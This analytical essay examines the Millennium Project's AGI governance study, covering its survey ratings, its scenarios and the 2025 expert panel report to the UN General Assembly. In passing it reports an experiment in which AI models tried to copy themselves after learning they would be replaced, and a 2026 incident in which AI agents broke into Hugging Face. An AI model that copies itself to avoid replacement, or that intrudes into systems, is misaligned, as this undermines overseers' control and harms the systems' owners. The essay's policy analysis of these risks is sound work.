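| UN AGI Agency with other bodies | 85 of 184 (46.2%) | 54 | 45 | 3.29 |
| AGI that no one owns | 84 of 187 (44.9%) | 57 | 46 | 3.26 |
| Internationally supervised chips | 75 of 180 (41.7%) | 41 | 64 | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 78 of 190 (41.1%) | 63 | 49 | 3.16 |

The TransInstitution's majority consists of one person, since 90 participants rated it high or very high and 89 did not.

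Even if the participants were a random sample of some larger group of informed people, a share near 50% from 180 answers would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 180), or about 7 percentage points either way. The difference between two such shares would have a margin of about 10 points if different people rated each model, but the highest and lowest shares in the table differ by only 9. Many of the same people presumably rated all five models, which would narrow the margin if those who liked one model tended to like the other, and widen it if they tended to dislike it. Checking this would require the individual answers, and the Phase 2 report contains only the totals.

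The means use more of the information because they distinguish "50/50" ratings from low ones. With "very high" as 5 and "very low" as 1, the TransInstitution leads supervised chips by 0.36, with a margin of error of about 0.24 on the same assumptions. That gap is probably not due to chance, but most of the smaller ones could easily be. Supervised chips also drop to last place, behind the agency with two divisions, because they drew the most low and very low ratings, 64 of 180. The panel was divided over supervised chips, whereas the two-division agency drew the largest share of "50/50" ratings, a third of its total. Every mean is closer to "50/50" than to "high", so the panel was not confident in any of the models.

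The panel came largely through the Millennium Project's network, which no formula can correct for, and the winning model is built around a concept from the project's chief executive. These ties may not have affected the result, but the lead is too small to rule out that they did.

The UN-led model and the ownerless one nearly tied, with 85 high ratings for one and 84 for the other, but these counts don't show whether the panel was split between central control and none. The ratings add up to 169, fewer than the 184 people who rated the UN-led model, so possibly nobody rated both models highly. It is also possible that nearly all the high ratings came from the same people. Those people could have been consistent, since a UN agency could oversee AGIs that nobody owns, and 47% of participants gave a top rating to a rule that would allow this.

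The word "effective" also makes the comparison harder. Participants rated how effective the ownerless model, a "decentralized emergence of AGI", would be, but the question didn't specify at what. Several people predicted in their comments that it would happen anyway, and some may have rated it highly for that reason. According to the executive summary, "most" of the panel wanted global and national governance with all stakeholders taking part, while "some" preferred a decentralised system with less regulation, but ratings of 47% and 45% are too close to support that contrast.

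### What participants proposed instead

Participants could describe a model of their own in Question 12. The Millennium Project printed dozens of replies without sorting or rating them, so the replies don't show what the panel preferred, but some are more concrete than the five models.

One participant wanted to copy aviation, in which each country has its own licences, inspections and penalties and the UN coordinates them. Aviation rules cover people as well as machines. Mechanics need licences, pilots take a test at least once a year, and inspectors make spot checks. The 41 rules focus on the AGI and its developer and include little about its operators' competence.

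Another considered medicines the only technology governed successfully. A drug company must test its product's effects and report the results before selling it. Agencies then monitor its use and can revoke the licence if unwanted effects appear. Strict conditions divide responsibility between producer and user, including responsibility for harm to others, and the World Health Organization watches and reports. The 41 rules include no power to revoke a licence.

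One supporter of ISO-style certification argued that developers would seek it because investors, company boards and government buyers would demand it. Such a scheme could begin without a treaty, but it wouldn't constrain a developer who doesn't need to satisfy them, such as a military laboratory.

The most modest proposal applied subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot. A UN agency would support citizens, civil society and states, and intervene only to the extent that they were unable to regulate themselves. That works for a state that lacks experts, but the agency could not intervene in a state that is able to regulate its developers and prefers not to, unless the proposal treated unwillingness as a kind of inability.

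How useful aviation and drug regulation are as models for governing AGI depends on how bad a first failure would be. Regulators made flying safe partly by studying crashes, and drug trials expose some people to harm to protect many more. The retired OECD expert argued in Phase 1 that even airlines and nuclear power stations aren't reliable enough to copy, because a single unaligned superintelligence could cause extinction. Regulation based on learning from accidents would come too late if the expert is right, but it is the best precedent available if AGI's accidents are serious but limited.

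### The scenarios

The same expert supported developing several models and stress-testing them against several possible futures. Phase 3 produced these futures as five scenarios. On 26 July 2024, the Millennium Project (2024) announced initial drafts, ranging "from failure to success", and named five authors: Goertzel, Glenn, Mariana Todorova, David Wood and José Cordeiro. Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro chair or co-chair the project's nodes in Bulgaria, the UK and Venezuela. The scenarios were still in peer review when the project put up the page *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025).

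The Millennium Project published the five scenarios on 15 August 2026 in *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, a 169-page volume that also contains the material from Phases 1 and 2. The press release describes them as detailed accounts of how the transition could go well or badly. It doesn't outline their plots, identify which author wrote which ending, or explain what separates success from failure.

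Four of the five authors belonged to the Phase 1 project team, and the fifth, Goertzel, was one of the 55 respondents. They may not agree on what success is. Goertzel thought it "kind of hopeless" to expect governments to keep up with AI and put more faith in voluntary agreements among companies, universities and researchers, while Glenn has argued for a treaty and a global system to enforce it. None of the five is Chinese, which is a gap in a study whose proposals depend heavily on China's cooperation.

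Wood published *Dateline* (2024), a story of failed governance, about seven weeks before the July announcement. It looks back from 1 January 2036, the day after the Phase 3 scenarios end. The author, subject and date all fit, so it may well be a version of Wood's Phase 3 scenario. The connection is unconfirmed, though, because Wood often writes about AI futures and had presented four other stories that February (Wood, 2024, *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*). *Dateline* is useful either way because the measures that fail in it closely resemble some in the Phase 2 survey.

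In the story, humanity ignores a series of warnings, some real and some invented. The real ones include the two crashes of Boeing 737 Max aircraft whose pilots could not regain control from the software. In one of the invented ones, a group opposed to technology uses an AI in 2028 to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. Researchers try to revive a European law on advanced AI that had never come into force, but national leaders dislike the experts' advice and the law remains unused. A year later, an AI-based religious sect almost starts a nuclear war.

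This world has some governance, because a coalition of safety advocates, officials and company staff wins pledges that AI will never have sole control of dangerous weapons, that an independent licensing body will audit advanced systems before release, and that work on tamper-proof remote shutdown will continue. But many politicians sign without meaning it and overlook violations, and secretive developers with far more money stay outside the coalition. After the near-war these developers speed up, fearing the sect will get superintelligence first. Then the climate tips into a new state, countries clash over attempts to repair it with AI, and somebody releases an updated virus. In the fighting that follows, malware disrupts communications and nuclear weapons launch unexpectedly, because they were more connected to faulty AI than anyone had realised.

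The pledges are sensible, but they fail because they don't bind the developers who matter most. The supervised-chips model, which had the lowest mean rating, would address this most directly, since a secret project would need hardware that the treaty kept in supervised centres. A UN agency or a TransInstitution would depend on the government of the country where the developer worked. Wood also blames a rigid division between narrow and general AI, which leaves separate groups responsible for the safety of each. That counts against the UN agency with two divisions, and against the distinction between narrow and general AI that the study is based on.

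The story is weak as an argument because it combines a pandemic, a sect, a climate emergency and a race to superintelligence, which makes it hard to tell which change in governance would have saved anybody. Wood's closing advice is more specific, and says that governments should agree on warning signs and act when they appear, favour technologies for auditing and control over raw capability, and give narrow AI defined roles in overseeing more powerful systems, much as in the TransInstitution model. Wood expects governance to grow step by step from simple beginnings rather than from a single grand negotiation.

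Wood later changed his priorities in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), a post on the blog dw2. He now ranked pausing the development of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI above working out how to govern AGI as it arrives. He estimated a roughly two-in-three chance that the world would pause, while one commenter put it at 1%.

Futurists write scenarios to explore how events might fit together and where a policy might fail, not to forecast what will happen. The five scenarios don't each have a one-in-five chance of coming true, and the Millennium Project mixed good and bad endings to illustrate a range of outcomes. Detail can mislead readers because it makes a story easier to believe but less likely. For example, the chance that the virus, the sect and the climate emergency all occur cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely of the three.

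## From the study to the 2025 report for the UN General Assembly

Glenn took the study's ideas to the UN before the scenarios were ready. On 9 September 2024, the Millennium Project and two partner organisations sent an open letter to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (Angelica, 2024) reports that 230 people from politics, business and research signed it. They warned that humanity could lose control of AGI without national licences and UN coordination, and asked for a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI. The convention could then lead to a specialised agency. Angelica, an adviser to the Millennium Project, supported the request by citing the TransInstitution's first place in the Phase 2 survey, but did not mention how narrow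 its lead was.

### From Seoul to Bratislava

About seven weeks later, Glenn spoke in Seoul at a meeting of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents. The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024) reported that the nine former presidents who attended decided to form a committee of experts to propose a global framework for regulating AI. Glenn's *Mini Trip Report Korea* (2024) described a narrower task, in which a group would write a statement on AGI for the Assembly's President that would lead to a special session on AGI. "I have been asked to help shape that document," Glenn added.

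The Council's chairman, Han Seung-soo, appointed the panel, and Glenn chaired it. The panel's terms of reference trace it to the Council's Seoul Declaration of 2024. They appear in an annex to the final report and in its Dutch translation, The Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*. The panel was to concentrate on AGI, which did not exist yet, stress the urgency of the subject, and help mobilise the Assembly. The terms also described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation. The panel was therefore following instructions as well as giving its opinion when it called AGI urgent and asked for a special session.

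The panel was to start meeting online in January 2025, which left about three months for a first version. A record fourteen former presidents discussed an interim report in Bratislava on 8 and 9 April. They welcomed it, asked the panel to finish it soon, and wanted Han to send the final text to the Assembly's President "for consideration and further action". On behalf of Slovakia, Galbavy (2025), in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, forwarded their declaration to the Secretary-General and asked the UN to circulate it as an Assembly document. This brought the declaration to the delegations' attention without committing any of them to it. The declaration has one paragraph on AGI and gives much more space to Gaza, Ukraine and the choice of the next Secretary-General.

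The final report came out on 28 May 2025. Di Berardo (2025) writes in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* that the Assembly's President had formally received it by then.

### Who issued the warning

Nine experts wrote the report for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, but NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* attributed it to the UN in their headlines.

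The UN's member states have disagreed about what the Council is. In 2009, Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine proposed making it an observer at the Assembly. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Debates Texts on Observer Status for Council of Presidents* (2009) summarises the debate. Saint Lucia's representative said the Council had existed since 1997 as a think tank for research and policy analysis. The United States replied that observers had to be intergovernmental organisations, and that accepting the Council would open the way for any prominent think tank. Russia agreed, and China pointed out that the Council's members were individuals. The sponsors withdrew the proposal five days later, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The Council was seeking observer status again when it met in Bratislava.

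Wood's blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords. This overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can vote on bills and delay them, while the Council has no vote in the Assembly and cannot bind it. Nor can the Council call a special session. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General does that at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states, currently 97 of 193. Even if a session were held, an Assembly resolution on AGI would be a recommendation, and a convention would bind only the countries that ratified it.

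### The nine members

Besides Glenn, the panel included five people with ties to the study or its funder. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the UK and the US, and Jaan Tallinn of Estonia were among the 55 AI leaders in Phase 1, and Russell also took part in the Phase 2 survey. Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria was on the study's project team and was one of the five scenario authors. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the study, and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica leads the institute's work on multilateral governance.

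The other three have no known tie to the study. Renan Araujo of Brazil works on international AGI governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Joon Ho Kwak is a technical adviser to South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs a Chinese national committee of experts on AI governance.

Anyone who cites the study and the report as two groups of experts reaching the same conclusion is counting several people twice. That overlap doesn't make the report wrong, and Bengio and Russell had their own reasons, independent of Glenn, for worrying about AGI. The support of Araujo, Kwak and Lan Xue adds more. Lan Xue's is probably the most valuable, since no Chinese author had worked on the scenarios, but Lan Xue sat on the panel as an independent expert, so the signature doesn't commit the Chinese government.

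### The case for urgency

All nine members believed that AGI could well arrive before 2030. They argued that governments had to begin at once because national and international governance would take years to set up. Glenn made the same argument in his earlier papers, and it has the same weakness, which is that the treaty might come too late.

The panel also argued that AGI needed separate attention because the risks of present AI come mainly from people who misuse it, whereas an AGI could devise and carry out a catastrophic plan by itself, and people might be unable to recognise the threat or respond to it. The panel added that current systems had already shown a tendency to preserve themselves, citing a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues. The researchers gave models a goal and let them discover documents suggesting that they would be replaced. Some models tried to copy themselves elsewhere.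 The experiment is good evidence that such models can behave this way when circumstances encourage it, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

The panel listed six outcomes to prevent:

- an irreversible loss of human control;
- the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including swarms of autonomous weapons;
- cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals;
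- extreme concentration of wealth and power;
- threats to humanity's existence;
- the loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI could bring.

Some of the risks on the list don't depend on AGI's special nature. New weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power would be dangerous even if no system ever met a definition of AGI. They are good reasons to govern advanced AI, but not to govern AGI separately.

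The report also contains more than one definition of AGI. In the introduction, the panel defined it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. The summary refers to "diverse" cognitive tasks, which is an easier standard to meet. The terms of reference, in the annex, describe a general-purpose AI that can "learn, edit its code, and act autonomously". This wording comes almost unchanged from the Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, but the terms of reference present it as a definition on which "most AGI experts agree". Diplomats drafting a convention would have to choose between these definitions, because a model that matches humans at most cognitive tasks but can't edit its own code would be AGI under the introduction's definition and not under the annex's.

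### What the panel asked for

The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and to consider four proposals there. The first is a Global AGI Observatory, which would track research and development and give member states early warnings. It would draw on the expertise of other UN bodies, including a scientific panel on AI that the UN was about to create.

An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. Both Wood's extract and the Dutch translation have only one sentence under this heading, which says that AGI needs robust governance and does not mention certification. The sentence repeats the opening of the chapter on the purpose of UN governance, so this looks like an editing mistake. Glenn supplied some of the missing content in the 2026 briefing, saying that the system would identify best practices and verify that an AGI was aligned with human values,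 under control and not deceptive. He did not specify who would do the verifying or how.

The panel also proposed a framework convention, a treaty in which countries first agree on aims and procedures and add detailed obligations later, as they did with the climate convention of 1992. An AGI convention would sort systems into tiers of risk. Lower tiers might need only common standards or licences, while countries might develop higher-risk AGI in joint research facilities. The convention would also set red lines for developers and define tripwires, which are capabilities that would trigger action if they appeared.

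Finally, the panel asked for a fast study of whether a UN AGI Agency was feasible. It mentioned the IAEA as a possible model but warned that governing AGI was far more complex than governing nuclear energy. The panel revived a model that the Phase 2 survey had left out.

| Phase 2 | 2025 report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI rules clearly separate from ANI rules | A session and a convention for AGI alone | Kept and extended |
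| Monitoring for early signs of superintelligence | An observatory that gives early warnings | Kept in a broader form |
| UN certification of national licensing | International certification of AGI | Kept, with few details |
| National licences for developers | Licensing as one possible part of a convention | Softened |
| A UN AGI Agency, whose existence most rules assume | A feasibility study | Softened |
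| A TransInstitution helped by narrow AI | Leadership by the UN | Left out |
| An off-switch that an AGI cannot disable | Red lines and tripwires, not yet defined | Left out as a specific rule |
| Embedded audits, user logs and surprise inspections | No equivalent | Left out |
| Interception of chips and limits on electricity | No equivalent | Left out |

The panel mostly kept the institutions and left out the rules about how an AGI should behave, although Phase 2's participants had preferred the reverse. The panel's choice is understandable, since the Assembly can set up a body or start negotiations but is poorly suited to designing a shutdown mechanism, and technical rules could be added later in the convention's protocols. Omitting chips and electricity was probably just prudent, since few governments would give the UN power to seize goods.

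The feasibility study is less of a retreat than it seems, because the panel's conclusion recommended a UN-led approach that includes "a dedicated agency for AGI" (in the Dutch, *een speciaal agentschap voor AGI*), as if the study had already supported creating one.

### How much came from the study

The sources document Glenn's own influence well. Before the Council met in Seoul, the Millennium Project asked for a special session. Glenn spoke at the meeting, and the Council asked for his help with the document. The terms of reference include both the special session and the study's definition of AGI.

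The survey's influence is harder to establish. The panel doesn't cite the survey or its ratings in its notes, and the study appears only in Glenn's biography, which lists its publications. For the framework convention, the panel cited a 2024 proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. For red lines, it cited a 2025 article by Russell and others. The certification system resembles the one in Phase 2, which is unlikely to be a coincidence since Glenn chaired the panel. But there is no evidence that the panel adopted it because of the survey ratings.

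### What the UN did next

Three months after the report came out, the Assembly created two bodies for AI in general. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025) reported the vote of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and in the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments exchange views with companies, researchers and civil society. Both bodies came from the Global Digital Compact, not from the AGI report. Governments had adopted the compact in September 2024, before Glenn's panel existed.

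Glenn promoted the report during the Assembly's meetings in New York that September. Glenn (2025), in *Mini Trip Report*, wrote that briefings for member states were being arranged, and that a dinner conversation with the Assembly's new President, Annalena Baerbock, touched on adding an AGI working group to the scientific panel. The Millennium Project (2025) reported that the Council had mentioned AGI in another declaration, and expected an informal group of countries to lead future coordination. But Baerbock did not mention AGI when she launched the Global Dialogue that same week. *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Baerbock, 2025) covered bias, deepfakes, AI's energy use and the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies.

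By May 2026 the proposals had made little progress. Glenn's briefing for the Council that month listed them under "For Discussion". Member states would still have to request the special session, and the feasibility study needed a draft resolution. Villalobos was leading work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute. Glenn also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which connects national parliaments, should write model legislation for licensing AGI. This would allow work on national licences to start without waiting for the Assembly.

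Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report there. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. There is no sign that the Assembly had agreed by early December 2026 to hold an AGI session, negotiate an AGI convention or commission the feasibility study.

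The political obstacles became clearer at the Assembly in September 2026. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards. Less than an hour later, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Outside the UN, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump that month (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*), and Washington announced an AI dialogue with China (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

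### Whether AGI needs its own place at the UN

The terms of reference list the work of UNESCO, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others, along with two Assembly resolutions, and justify a separate process on the grounds that these efforts "have focused more on narrower forms of AI". That is broadly fair, but the list also includes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

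Bengio's experience on the scientific panel suggests a better argument for a session on AGI. In remarks that Glenn quoted in May 2026, Bengio said that the panel had no AGI working group and that its members worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights. Both industry-affiliated members and "ordinary academics" resisted subjects they considered hypothetical. Bengio expected the panel to mention deception by AI, but not the loss of control that might follow. If a general body spends its time on problems that people already have, a session on AGI would at least guarantee some time for problems that have not yet occurred.

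But the scientific panel did address loss of control that September, in a brief on AI agents and misalignment. The brief drew on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Borenstein summarised its warning as a "slight but real potential of catastrophic and irreversible harm". A body for AI in general had therefore covered the AGI panel's central concern by examining what existing agents had done, without having to decide whether they were AGI. This partly weakens the argument for treating AGI separately, but the brief came after a break-in, and Glenn's panel wanted governments to act before one happened.

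An observatory would also duplicate some of the scientific panel's work. Both would study advanced AI and warn governments about it, and they would probably consult many of the same experts. The observatory might still be useful if it tracked development continuously, which an annual report can't do. But giving the scientific panel that task would be simpler than creating another institution, and Glenn's interest in a working group within the panel is consistent with that approach.

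The UN's weak enforcement powers are a more serious difficulty, but they would affect a treaty on all AI and one on AGI equally. Without the United States, neither treaty would bind the American companies that build the strongest models. Wood, a supporter of the report, doubted that the Assembly would "ever pay sufficient attention" to AGI and wondered whether such reports would "gather dust". Wood proposed that people press their own foreign ministries to demand time for the subject and concrete action afterwards. This at least addresses the right audience, since governments, unlike the Council, can call a special session.

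Glenn's position on whether to govern narrow AI and AGI separately has shifted. The 2024 open letter proposed one convention with sections on narrow AI and AGI. The 2025 report proposed a convention on AGI alone, and the 2026 briefing proposed a treaty on "AI and AGI" and an "AI/AGI Agency". The two-section convention looks like the best of these designs, because it would cover a system whether or not it counted as AGI, and a dispute over that question would affect only which rules applied. But it would also give governments more to argue about and probably take longer to negotiate.
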